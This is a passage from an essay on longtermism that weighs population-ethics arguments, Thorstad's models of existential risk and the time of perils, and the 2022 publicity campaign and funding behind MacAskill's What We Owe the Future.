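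In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell complained that Setiya mentioned the repugnant conclusion as a cost of MacAskill's view but listed no costs of his own view, neutrality. Neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. Chappell argued that it also implies that a good enough party for people alive today could make up for the end of everything afterwards. Readers who find this tolerable because they would be at the party can imagine that Cleopatra had made the same choice, in which case they would never have existed.

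The rock example is the more convincing of the two. One commenter replied that people already born naturally think of Cleopatra's party as taking something away from them, while someone who never existed would have nothing to lose. The commenter also noted that people plant trees and contribute to science partly because they expect civilisation to continue. Under neutrality, ending humanity would be the better choice only in a world where hardly anyone wanted humanity to continue.

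Chappell nonetheless wants a theory that ranks utopia above the rock. He suggests that each extra good life might have positive value, but less of it as the population grows. Setiya has moved in a similar direction. In a talk for Long Now Boston, he described an alternative view on which the number of lives does not matter in itself, and we should care instead about continuing the human story, in which injustice and ignorance have yet to be overcome. On this view, extinction would be a great loss, as it is for Ord, but the loss would not be a thousand times greater if the future had a thousand times as many people. In the launch-day discussion, MacAskill named Setiya's review as an example of criticism well worth engaging with.

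In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Melinda Roberts (2025) accepts that Broome refuted the unrestricted version of neutrality and tries to repair it. In her version, adding people leaves the world exactly as good as before only if no other outcome would be better for those people. In the first example, this makes C as good as A, because the third person can't do better than 5. The principle does not cover B, because the same person could have had 5 instead of 4. Creating that person at 4 may therefore make things worse, even though the person is happy and nobody else suffers.

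This removes the original contradiction without appealing to parity. It is less clear how it would handle two different possible people, such as Angela at 4 and Bob at 5, neither of whom could have had the other's life. On the restriction as stated, creating either one is exactly as good as creating nobody, so the two are equally good and the problem returns. Roberts says the restriction can take several forms, and one of them would have to cover such cases.

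### The repugnant conclusion

Rejecting neutrality raises a different problem. MacAskill favours something close to the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being. This view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

A person can reach this conclusion without assuming that well-being can be added up across people. In Alexander's version, 100 is the happiest anyone can be and 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

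| World | Population and happiness | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 500 |
| B | 5 billion at 100 and 5 billion at 80 | 900 |
| C | 10 billion at 95 | 950 |
| Next | 20 billion at 90 | 1,800 |
| Next | 40 billion at 85 | 3,400 |
| Last | 1 quadrillion at 0.01 | 10,000 |

B seems at least as good as A, because it adds people who are glad to be alive and harms nobody. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, removes an undeserved inequality and raises the average from 90 to 95. Repeating these two moves eventually leads to the last world. Alexander stops at a trillion people, but at a happiness of 0.01 it takes more than 50 trillion to beat World A on the total view. This slip doesn't affect the argument, because the population has no upper limit.

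MacAskill concedes that the conclusion is unintuitive but doesn't think this is a good enough reason to reject the total view. He replies in part that lives just above zero may be better than they sound. People often go on living out of stubbornness or moral conviction even when life is worse than nothing, so the lives of those close to suicide are a poor guide to what a life at zero is like. He also mentions a public statement, which he and 28 other philosophers signed, that implying the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive objection to a theory. Plant worried that readers might take this for a grudging consensus in favour of the total view, when many philosophers still reject that view outright. The statement doesn't endorse the total view, and a philosopher could sign it while believing that some other theory is correct.

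MacAskill's better argument is that the alternatives have serious problems too. One is a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if it is above some level of well-being. Suppose the level is 5. A hundred people at 4 are each one point short, so creating them makes the world worse by 100. Creating a single person in torment at −50 makes it worse by 55. It would then be better to create the tormented person than the hundred mildly happy ones. A view on which new people must raise average well-being also has bad implications. If 5 billion people are in hell at −100, adding another 5 billion at −90 raises the average, but it is obviously bad.

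MacAskill is unsure which theory is right, so he settles on a critical level that is "low but positive". This compromise still implies that an enormous population with lives just above that level is better than a small, very happy one, and that creating enough people with lives just below it is worse than creating someone in torment. Plant treats it as practically the same as the total view, which seems right for most choices about the future.

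Alexander refuses to accept the argument. He compares a moral philosopher to a mugger who jumps out of the bushes and proves from harmless premises that you must give him your wallet. His first response is "Just don't create new people!" If pressed for a rule, he would say that it is always bad to create people with lives below zero, and neutral to slightly bad to create people whose lives are positive but below average. If somebody derives something terrible from that rule too, he would stay in World A and either switch to other axioms or stop extending axioms to extreme cases.

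This response is more defensible than Alexander claims. If several principles together lead to an absurd result, at least one of them is false, and a person may reasonably be more confident that World A is better than the last world than that every step was sound. But his rule doesn't help much. If creating people with below-average lives is slightly bad, then creating enough of them is worse than creating one person in torment. Critical-level views have the same problem. Alexander also says in the review that it would be "extra bad" if humanity went extinct, which is hard to reconcile with denying that there is anything good about creating happy people, unless he has a reason like Setiya's human story or Ord's debt to the past.

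Roberts's restricted neutrality offers a principled reason to refuse the first step. The extra 5 billion people in B have a happiness of 80, but they would have 95 in C. When C is an option, creating them at 80 is no longer neutral, so B may be worse than A. Alexander says he would ask a friendly AI where a series of switches was leading and refuse the first one if he disliked the answer. On Roberts's view, he would be right to look ahead, because the other available options affect how good the first switch is.

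Chappell replies that the puzzle also arises within a single life. A life made up of an immense number of barely pleasant moments seems worse than a century in utopia, even if its total happiness is greater. Neutrality about extra moments of life can't solve this, because it would make an early death harmless. Whatever does solve it might also work for populations. The comparison shows that adding up small goods causes problems outside population ethics too. It is weaker as an argument against neutrality about extra people, because never being conceived, unlike dying young, doesn't deprive anyone of anything.

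### Whether anything would change

Plant's remaining objections are practical. He doubts that people can deliberately shape the far future, and thinks MacAskill's history of abolition doesn't show otherwise. He argues that campaigners for women's rights, gay rights and animal rights tended to have similar ideas at around the same time, so if one of them had never been born, another would probably have made the case within decades. Even if the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, that is a very short time compared with a million years. MacAskill answers that AGI could make values last longer than they ever have. Plant suspects this is special pleading, since people always think their own time is special, and he notes that MacAskill had argued in an academic paper against the idea that we live at the most influential time in history.

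He also asks what the moral revolution would consist of, since people have reason, for their own sake, to prevent pandemics and wars, make AI safe and protect liberal institutions. Alexander agrees. He writes that warning people that a misaligned AI might kill everyone now under 50 gets their attention more effectively than asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Eli Lifland, whose estimates of AI risk were much higher than MacAskill's, told him that longtermism is still needed to put existential risk reliably ahead of other causes. Alexander was not sure, but he thought MacAskill must agree with Lifland, because otherwise MacAskill would have had no reason to write the book.

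Who is right depends largely on how big the risks are. If there is a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will kill everyone this century, the expected toll among 8 billion people is about 270 million, and preventing it is urgent even without counting future generations. If the chance is two in a million, as James Fodor estimates, the expected toll is 16,000, and an engineered pandemic would rank well below malaria unless the people who would never be born also count.

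## Whether the danger is temporary, and why the argument needs it to be

Saving humanity from a plague in 2090 achieves much less if a war destroys humanity in 2190. The value of preventing an existential catastrophe now therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Ord believes they can be very safe, and the largest claims for the importance of reducing existential risk hold only if he is right.

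### The Precipice as a period of history

*The Precipice* is named after an era that Ord dates from the first atomic bomb in 1945, when he thinks the threat people pose to themselves first exceeded the threat from nature. He took the idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some place limits on that power and get through their "time of perils", while others perish. Ord agrees with Sagan that humanity has grown powerful faster than it has grown wise. He puts the existential risk at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for this one, and expects it to keep rising unless wisdom catches up.

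Ord thinks the era will last a few centuries at most, because humanity could not survive it for much longer. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and a 2.6 per cent chance of lasting twenty. So either people reduce the risk or they destroy themselves. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives no reason to expect that people will reduce the risk. Ord expects them to because they cause most of it and so can also reduce it.

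He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future to aim for, and finally pursue that future. According to passages quoted in *What is existential security*, an online essay about the book, reaching existential security requires both dealing with present risks and making lasting changes so that such risks never again pose a serious threat.

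Ord thinks a risk of 1 per cent per century would still be too high, because humanity would then last only another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on), humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however long the future lasted. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk could also be low enough, since 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

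### What happens if the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, worked out what follows if existential security never comes. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts with a model in which every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. All catastrophes in the model are extinctions, so nothing of value comes after one. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

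v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of one in six per century, this is 5v, so the whole future is worth five centuries. If people eliminated this century's risk but not later risks, they would be certain to survive this century and would then face the same prospects as before, for a total of 6v. The gain would be v, the value of one century.

Eliminating this century's risk adds v to the value of the future, whatever the level of risk. At 1 per cent, for example, it raises that value from 99v to 100v. A higher risk gives people more to remove but leaves them less future to save, and the two effects cancel. If people can remove only a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, a higher risk makes their work less valuable. Removing that point adds 0.5v when the risk is 2 per cent, but only 0.06v when it is one in six.

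Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. At a constant risk of one in six per century, and with about 10 billion people in each century, the expected number is about 50 billion. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad identifies a common error in such calculations as ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after someone has reduced a particular risk. Background risk also threatens MacAskill's hopes for trajectory change, because better values can last only as long as there are people to hold them. At this level of risk, even a perfectly persistent improvement would last about five centuries.

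The result is very different if the risk later falls. Suppose it is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. Surviving this century is worth 10,000v, counting the century itself. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of survival from five-sixths to certainty, which adds a sixth of 10,000v, or about 1,667v. When only one century is dangerous, the gain in centuries always equals the ratio between the two risks, and one in six is about 1,667 times 1 in 10,000. High risk today therefore makes safety enormously valuable only if the risk will be far lower afterwards.

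The table below applies Thorstad's formula to longer periods of danger. It shows how many centuries of value people would gain by eliminating this century's risk, assuming every dangerous century carries a one-in-six risk.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 100 | Later risk of 1 in 1,000 | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 17 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 3 centuries | 12 | 116 | 1,158 |
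| 10 centuries | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

Thorstad compares two people who both have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. One faces this for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the days he has.

But even a gain of one century is large. At $4,000 per life, a billion dollars spent on bednets saves 250,000 people. If a century is worth 10 billion lives, the same money spent on existential risk does as much good if it removes one part in 40,000 of this century's risk. If the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 next century, removing one part in 67 million is enough. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today alone, but he disputes that its value is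 astronomical.

### How much Ord had already seen

Ord reached much the same result years earlier. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he found that the value of reducing the risk was "large, but not overwhelming" on a simple and natural model, and he looked for the assumptions that would make it vast. Thorstad credits the simple model to *The Precipice* and to Ord's earlier work. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a first version of his paper, he says he is extending a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

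When *The Precipice* came out, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people who dismiss existential risk because it is small forget that a small risk means a long future to protect. He added that his allies, who argue that the work is important because the risk is high, might also be mistaken. He thought that allowing for a later fall in risk would solve the problem. So he and Thorstad agree on the mathematics but disagree about how likely that fall is.

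Thorstad also tested other ways to make the value of reducing risk astronomical. People might lower the risk in every future century by founding lasting institutions. If the risk is one in six per century, halving it forever would add 6v, and cutting it by 90 per cent would add 54v. Later centuries might also be better or have more people. Eliminating this century's risk would then add 6v if value grows in proportion to time, and 66v if it grows with the square of time.

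Thorstad's appendix contains a more serious exception. If people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, value might grow with the cube of time. By his formula, eliminating this century's risk would then add about 1,086v, even if the risk in later centuries never fell. But nearly all of that value comes within the next 50 centuries, so the expansion would have to start almost immediately. Thorstad doubts that it will, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

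### Reasons to expect a fall

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful. By their reasoning, the danger will probably grow unless something else changes. Thorstad examines three things that might change.

One reason the danger might be temporary is that people may settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Thorstad answers that this mainly protects against natural hazards, which make up very little of the total risk Ord estimates. He thinks a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth could probably also overcome a few colonists on Mars, and that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth could probably also get their germs onto a spacecraft. His point about germs is less convincing, because a journey of several months would act as a strict quarantine, at least against an accidental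 outbreak. Settlements around different stars would have years to prepare for a threat from one another, but building them would take many millennia. If the risk stayed at one in six per century until then, humanity would probably not survive long enough to build them.

Ord relies more on wisdom. He treats humanity as a single agent, still young, that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individuals stayed much as they are. Thorstad complains that Ord doesn't explain why this should happen or how it would make the risk fall so far. On unity, Thorstad argues that the largest countries each contain at least a twentieth of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to protect itself as they do. A twentyfold fall would bring the risk to 1 in 120, and eliminating this century's risk would then be worth at most 20v. He also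 doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad's calculation about unity measures how much a government would care about safety, not how safe it would make people. Two countries racing to build a dangerous technology may both know that the race is reckless, and a treaty could end it without either of them caring more about safety. Ord also gives some reasons why progress might last. Researching existential risks, or building an institution to manage them, could take one century's work and protect people for many. There may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. And global institutions are possible now, which they weren't five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic. These points make a fall in risk plausible, but a fall by a factor of a thousand or more within a few centuries needs a more detailed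 explanation than Ord provides.

Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic argument one of the best for the view that the danger is temporary. As people grow richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. It may climb for centuries, but under certain conditions it then falls towards zero.

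Thorstad objects that the risks that worry Ord most come from technology, not consumption. Moving workers into safety research may not help if safety technology is also dangerous. People who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord himself thinks research into deflection would be a mistake. The model also assumes that society spends its money as well as possible, but each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others. Ord complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

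The last route is safe advanced AI, which could find dangerous pathogens, enforce treaties and prevent wars. Thorstad mentions it only in a footnote, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large gap in his case, because AI makes up more than half of the risk Ord describes. For the danger to end, humanity would have to get through the dangerous transition to AI, and AI would then have to suppress engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of, which make up most of the remaining risk. That would probably require close surveillance of everyone, which in the wrong hands could become a permanent tyranny.

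### How confident one has to be

Thorstad concludes that the arguments he examines are inconclusive, but an inconclusive argument may be enough for someone who decides by expected value. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at one in six. Eliminating this century's risk is then worth about 168v (0.1 × 1,667 + 0.9 × 1). The possibility of later safety accounts for most of that expected value unless she gives it a chance below about 1 in 1,700. Thorstad's doubts are good reasons to assign it a low probability, but hardly one below 1 in 1,700.

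This reply becomes less attractive when the probabilities are very small. A commenter on the online essay *The discount rate is not zero* guessed that the risk in a stable future might be 1 in a million per century. In that case, even a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching such a future would add about 167v. Someone could keep imagining safer futures with lower probabilities, which leads back to the fanaticism that troubled Beckstead.

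MacAskill once argued that people should start very sceptical that their own time is special. If humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most important is one in a million before anyone looks at the evidence. Ord replied to Wiblin and colleagues that some decisive events can happen only once. An early extinction rules out a later one, and achieving existential security might do the same, so the probability should be concentrated in the early centuries. About 5 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he put the starting chance near 1 in 20. Even someone who gave his approach only a 10 per cent chance of being right would get about 1 in 200.

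He admitted that his method gives a strange result when applied to the past, because it implies that the most important time is almost certainly over. But a starting chance of 1 in 200 is far better for his case than one in a million. Neither
figure shows whether safety will follow, because a century can also be the most important one if it is humanity's last.

### The Long Reflection

Ord and MacAskill use the term "Long Reflection" for a period when humanity is safe and can think carefully, without hurry, about how best to fulfil its potential. If the future may last a billion years, humanity loses little by waiting, since even 10,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of that span.

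Advanced AI complicates this order. If humanity can't become safe without AI, people will have to instruct that AI before the reflection begins, and poor instructions could settle the questions they meant to leave open. If the AI understood human values well enough, it could do much of the reflecting itself and the reflection need not be long, but people would still have to decide whether to trust its answers.

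It is also unclear who would conduct the reflection. Anyone could join the discussion, but somebody has to decide when it is over and what it has concluded. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is good to create happy people, so unanimity looks unlikely. A majority vote would let the largest religious or political bloc choose the future for everyone else, and relying on a panel of experts would leave the choice to a few people.

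In the meantime, everyone else would have to wait. A group that left for another star, or built an AI to promote its own creed, could decide part of the future before the discussion ended, and those who expected to lose the argument would have the most reason to act early. Stopping them would require an authority that could watch and restrain every such group, possibly for thousands of years. This authority would need much of the power of the institution described in *AGI and Lock-in*, though it would use that power to keep options open.

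A milder version would forbid only irreversible steps. Somebody would still have to judge which steps were irreversible and enforce that judgement against the world's most powerful countries and companies. Preventing value lock-in would require an authority strong enough to do this, and such an authority might never give up its power.

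## The publicity campaigns and whom they reached

Before 2022, longtermist arguments reached few people outside universities, effective altruism and the technology industry. Reviewers had praised *The Precipice* in prominent publications, but the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), who opposes longtermism, dates the movement's "coming out party" to the summer of 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. By then, MacAskill and his colleagues had been preparing the launch for months.

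### Aiming for the bestseller list

After *What We Owe the Future* was finished, Abie Rohrig joined MacAskill's team to run the publicity. The campaign began within the effective altruism movement. By 31 March 2022, MacAskill had posted *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (2022) on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asking supporters to pre-order the book, which would go on sale four and a half months later. He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He wanted to reach philanthropists, political decision-makers and people choosing careers, and he thought a place on the New York Times bestseller list would be "a huge win".

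Pre-orders help a book onto that list because they all count as first-week sales. If a book gets 300 orders a week for the 20 weeks before publication and 2,000 more in the week it comes out, its first-week total is 8,000. Another book that sells 400 copies a week for 20 weeks sells just as many but may never come near the list. Bestseller status therefore shows that many sales were counted in the same week, and is a much poorer guide to how many people eventually bought the book.

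Early orders also lead bookshops to stock more copies of a book and display it more prominently on their websites and shelves. Shops have to decide how many copies to stock before they know how well a book will sell, and MacAskill feared that Amazon and Barnes & Noble would take his for "just another philosophy book" and buy very few. Shops had stocked too few copies of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so they ran out after Elon Musk tweeted about it, and the book lost some of its momentum.

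MacAskill cited a 2004 study which found that appearing on the bestseller list raised a book's first-year sales by 13 or 14 per cent on average, and by 57 per cent for first-time authors. He had already published *Doing Good Better*, so the lower figure was probably the better guide for him. That gain alone would hardly justify so much effort, but a listing also brings press invitations, and MacAskill wanted to use the launch to get journalists talking about longtermism.

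The campaign had two stages. In the spring, MacAskill asked committed supporters to order the book, but told those whose social media followers were mostly outside the movement to wait before promoting it, because few people buy a book so long before they can read it. He encouraged supporters to choose the hardcover, which had its own bestseller list, and offered video calls to eight randomly chosen people who ordered. Rohrig planned to start seeking pre-orders from the public in mid-June, eight weeks before publication.

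He put off large giveaways until after the launch, although supporters were already giving away *The Precipice* in large numbers. Until then he wanted what he called "organic" sales, orders of 20 copies or fewer that individuals placed and paid for themselves.

Rohrig asked forum readers whom to approach and where to advertise. One listed famous people from Bill Gates to the Obamas, reasoning "go big or go home". Others recommended climate podcasts, school libraries, and writers on self-improvement, whose readers might be open to changing careers. Somebody proposed that anyone who bought more than 25 copies could qualify for a two-day visit to the campus of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, including dinner with MacAskill and the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The reply was that bulk orders do not count towards bestseller rankings. Another reader warned that a place on the list was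 not worth any damage to the movement's reputation. There is no sign that the team took up the dinner idea, but it shows that Bankman-Fried seemed a natural attraction to supporters that spring.

### The launch

Most of the coverage came within a few weeks of publication on 16 August. One supporter who tried to keep track soon counted 16 podcasts, 18 articles and six other items, five of them YouTube videos. The New Yorker published a profile of about 10,000 words by a writer who had spent several days with MacAskill, and Time put its article about effective altruism on the cover. The popular animation channel Kurzgesagt released a video on the collapse of civilisation. In September, MacAskill appeared on the American television comedy programme *The Daily Show*, where the audience applauded when he said that he gives away half his income.

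MacAskill supplied much of this material himself. Of the 18 articles, four were essays he adapted from the book for the New York Times, the BBC, Foreign Affairs and The Atlantic. Wired printed an extract, and the website Five Books asked him to recommend other reading. Only four were reviews, two of them on blogs. The other eight were profiles, interviews, and introductions to the movement or its ideas. A reader who followed the launch closely would have met the argument mostly in MacAskill's words or an interviewer's summary, with few objections. This is normal for a book launch, which depends on access to the author. The more searching criticism came later.

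The podcasts reached several kinds of listener. Ezra Klein covers politics and policy, Tyler Cowen economics, and Sean Carroll science and philosophy. Tim Ferriss, Ali Abdaal and Ryan Holiday have large followings among people who want to work or live better, the audience several forum readers had recommended. The conversations on the 80,000 Hours podcast and Abdaal's show each lasted about three hours, long enough to explain the ideas properly.

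These audiences overlap, however, and some already belonged to or sympathised with the movement. MacAskill had co-founded 80,000 Hours. Sam Harris had endorsed the book before it came out and had introduced quite a few people to effective altruism. Nearly all the coverage was in English. On launch day, MacAskill said that Swedish, Dutch and Korean editions were on the way and that he was discussing a German one. He said that plenty of people were willing to translate the book into other languages, but that reputable publishers were hard to find.

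Musk's endorsement probably reached more people than most of these appearances. He recommended the book and called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". The philosopher Émile P. Torres, one of longtermism's most persistent critics, quotes the remark in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) as a sign of the movement's success with billionaires. In Torres's view, longtermists had first won over wealthy donors and people in government, and the "media blitz" was a second phase, in which they were selling the idea to the public. Musk's support brought the book attention, but it also made it easy for opponents to present longtermism as a philosophy for the very rich.

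Scott Alexander was friendlier and just as struck by the scale of the publicity. He joked that if the point of publishing a book is to have a public relations campaign, MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare".

On launch day, a reader asked MacAskill whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar. He answered that he spoke only for himself and did not want people to think there was a single "EA view", but he knew that many would take his words as the movement's and that the New Yorker and Time profiles would make this worse. He did not know what to do about it and asked for advice.

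Another reader asked if the team had a plan for hostile coverage. MacAskill thought that some criticism deserved an answer but that it was often best not to engage with critics who clearly misrepresented the book. The reader objected that Torres kept writing for large outlets, that nobody from the movement had replied in them, and that people who knew nothing else about longtermism might take the silence as an admission. In July, before the campaign peaked, the top Google result for "longtermism" had been an article by Torres. Positive coverage in August made such articles less prominent for a while but did not address their criticisms.

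### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest publicly disclosed funder of promotion for both books. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants for the two books include the following.

| Book | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Promotion, January 2020 | $38,350 |
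| | Copies for people attending a conference at Stanford | up to $24,000 |
| | Essay contest, October 2021 | $195,470 |
| | Essay contest, January 2023 | $73,000 |
| | Essay contest, March 2024 | $76,382 |
| *What We Owe the Future* | Student groups' copies, through a British foundation, March 2023 | $37,128 |
| | Student groups' copies, through its American counterpart, March 2023 | $75,617 |
| | Essay contest | $80,500 |

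These grants come to about $407,000 for Ord's book and $193,000 for MacAskill's. MacAskill's book had by far the bigger launch but received less than half as much, so the grants cannot have paid for most of the publicity in 2022.

Only the first grant for *The Precipice*, less than a tenth of the total, supported its publication. It went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hoped the book would teach people inside and outside the movement about longtermism. Nearly all the rest paid for giving the book to students. Open Philanthropy paid for attendees' copies at the Stanford conference on existential risk. The essay contests were more ambitious because entrants had to read the book they received.

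One of the contests invited students aged 13 to 24 to submit up to 1,200 words on a set question, according to CollegeXpress' *Eon Essay Contest on The Precipice*. It offered $42,000 in prizes, with a first prize of $15,000, three prizes of $5,000 and six of $2,000. The money for the first contest also paid for copies of the book to mail to contestants and for people to review the entries, according to Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest* (2021).

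In an older copy of the same page, Open Philanthropy put the amount for that contest at $240,000, with otherwise identical wording. The lower figure is more recent, so it is probably closer to what the organisers finally received. Open Philanthropy does not explain the revision, but the contest may have cost less than planned.

The contests were also meant to find recruits. In *Announcing a Student Essay Contest on The Precipice*, Singh and AW told people who ran other student programmes that the organisers might be able to pass on information about those programmes to entrants, so a teenager who entered for the money might also hear about a course or a summer programme. They looked for graders among students who already knew effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the next contest, classed the grant as "growing and empowering the community" of people who work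 on global catastrophic risks. The third contest, recorded in Good Ventures' *Eon Essay Contest* (2024), was also open to high school students and other young people.

Open Philanthropy made a grant to reimburse student organisers who bought copies of *What We Owe the Future* for reading groups and club events. It made a similar grant in the United States at the same time, which Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* dates to March 2023, seven months after the launch. The two grants would buy about 3,750 copies at Amazon's pre-publication hardcover price of $30, and more with bulk discounts or paperbacks. Open Philanthropy also paid for an essay contest on the book, including prizes, copies, judges and some marketing.

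None of these grants paid for the 2022 launch. Rohrig used an email address at the Forethought Foundation, a research group that MacAskill directed, so the foundation may have paid for his work from its general budget. If so, a donor to the foundation could have paid for publicity without making any grant that mentioned the book.

Open Philanthropy sometimes published grants for book publicity. It records giving $45,000 for a publicity assistant for *The Long View*, a book by the journalist Richard Fisher that features longtermism. That is more than it had given to promote *The Precipice* at publication. Since it published such a small grant for a less prominent book, the lack of a published record of a much larger one for MacAskill's launch is some evidence that it never made one, though general support could have paid for publicity without being listed as a publicity grant.

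### The ten-million-dollar claim

Torres (2022) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 22 November 2022 that an "enormous promotional budget of roughly $10 million" had helped to make *What We Owe the Future* a bestseller. This is the best-known figure for the 2022 campaign, but the article gave no source for it.

Torres reported the following month, in Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, that according to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, MacAskill had hired several public relations firms and paid one of them $12,000 a month. The person also said that MacAskill's team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million for the whole promotional budget, to be funded partly by Moskovitz.

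This is a much weaker claim than the one in the Bulletin. Even if Torres's source was completely accurate, the ceiling that someone floated may never have become a budget, and the team could have spent a small fraction of $10 million. The same article ends with a different claim, that leading effective altruists "were offered literally millions" to boost book sales, but they could have refused the offer or used only part of it.

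Readers of the EA Forum were sceptical of the $10 million figure. One calculated that at $12,000 a month per firm, MacAskill would have had to hire nearly 140 publicity firms for six months to spend that much (12,000 × 6 × 139 ≈ 10 million), and suggested that somebody had added a zero or two. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't rule out the figure, because advertising, videos and free copies can cost far more than publicists. Another reader thought that the publisher might have paid for some of the promotion. A third remembered seeing a second source for the spending, but could not find it and told others to disregard the comment.

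Torres cites a Washington Post report that Open Philanthropy had put some $234 million into effective altruism's own growth, so the movement could have afforded $10 million for its most important book in years. But the details Torres gives suggest a smaller sum. One firm at $12,000 a month would cost $72,000 over six months, and five such firms would cost $360,000. Reaching $10 million would take something like a national advertising campaign, and Torres does not describe one. The total was probably hundreds of thousands of dollars, though a few million is possible.

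MacAskill does not appear to have published his own figure for the publicity budget. When the Bulletin contacted him before printing Torres's article, it asked about the climate scientists he had thanked in the book, not about the budget. His team's complaint to the magazine, *A Letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, was about the same scientists, and whether his researchers had really consulted five of them. Neither exchange is an admission about the money, but publishing the budget would have settled the argument.

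Torres also accused MacAskill of misleading *The Daily Show*'s audience by talking about his donations while leaving out the money behind the book. This is unfair, because a promotional budget is not personal income, and giving away half of one's salary is a sacrifice no matter who pays the publicists. Cost-effectiveness is a more reasonable worry. In his first book, MacAskill taught readers to ask how much good each dollar does, and one forum reader found it odd to spend millions promoting a book without strong evidence that it would have an impact, especially when many people thought *The Precipice* was better. Another reader, who thought MacAskill's book was confused about AI, still considered heavy spending reasonable for an author who believed his book was important.

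### Buyers, readers and recruits

The book became a bestseller, as both Crary and Torres acknowledge. On launch day, someone on the forum noted that it was number 52 on Amazon's list and that reaching 50 would put it on the first page. Another reader wanted it at least to overtake *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, a 1969 children's picture book, which was at number 21. Amazon's ranking reflects recent orders and changes constantly, so a book's rank on the day of its greatest publicity is close to the highest it is likely to reach.

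These early sales overstate how many new people the book reached. MacAskill first asked EA Forum readers to order it. Their orders helped persuade shops to stock the book and may have helped it onto the bestseller lists, but most of these buyers needed little introduction to longtermism. Local groups could also use the movement's money to buy copies for their members. The campaign was designed to turn support inside the movement into attention outside it, and because it succeeded, the sales figures are a less reliable sign of public interest.

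Somebody who listened to MacAskill for three hours would understand his main argument without buying *What We Owe the Future*, while many people who buy a serious hardcover never finish it. The podcasts and videos may therefore have done more than sales to spread the idea. *The Precipice*, by contrast, had a modest launch at the start of the pandemic and reached readers through years of giveaways, conferences and contests, most of which gave copies to people with some reason to read them.

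It is much harder to say how many readers changed their careers or their giving. MacAskill wrote that people often asked him during the campaign what they could do, and that he was glad he could direct donors to Giving What We Can's new Longtermism Fund. Torres saw this as a sales pitch for an organisation MacAskill had co-founded. Donating to the fund was an easy step for someone who had just read the book, but a change of career takes years. By the time people make one, they have usually read other things and met people in the movement, so it is difficult to credit one book even when they name it themselves.

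Torres quotes two pieces on building the movement that help in judging the results. One argues that people want to join only if they both know what the movement is and think well of it. In the other, a researcher at FHI calls these awareness and inclination, and considers inclination at least comparable in importance to awareness. The researcher also advises reaching respected communicators early, so that people first hear about effective altruism from someone they admire. MacAskill's launch followed this advice closely. Awareness and goodwill rose together in August 2022 but diverged in November.

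### After the collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in mid-November 2022, less than three months after the launch. Bankman-Fried had secretly moved customers' money to his own trading firm, and about a million creditors were waiting to be repaid. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when he encouraged him over lunch to take a highly paid job and give the money away, which the movement calls "earning to give".

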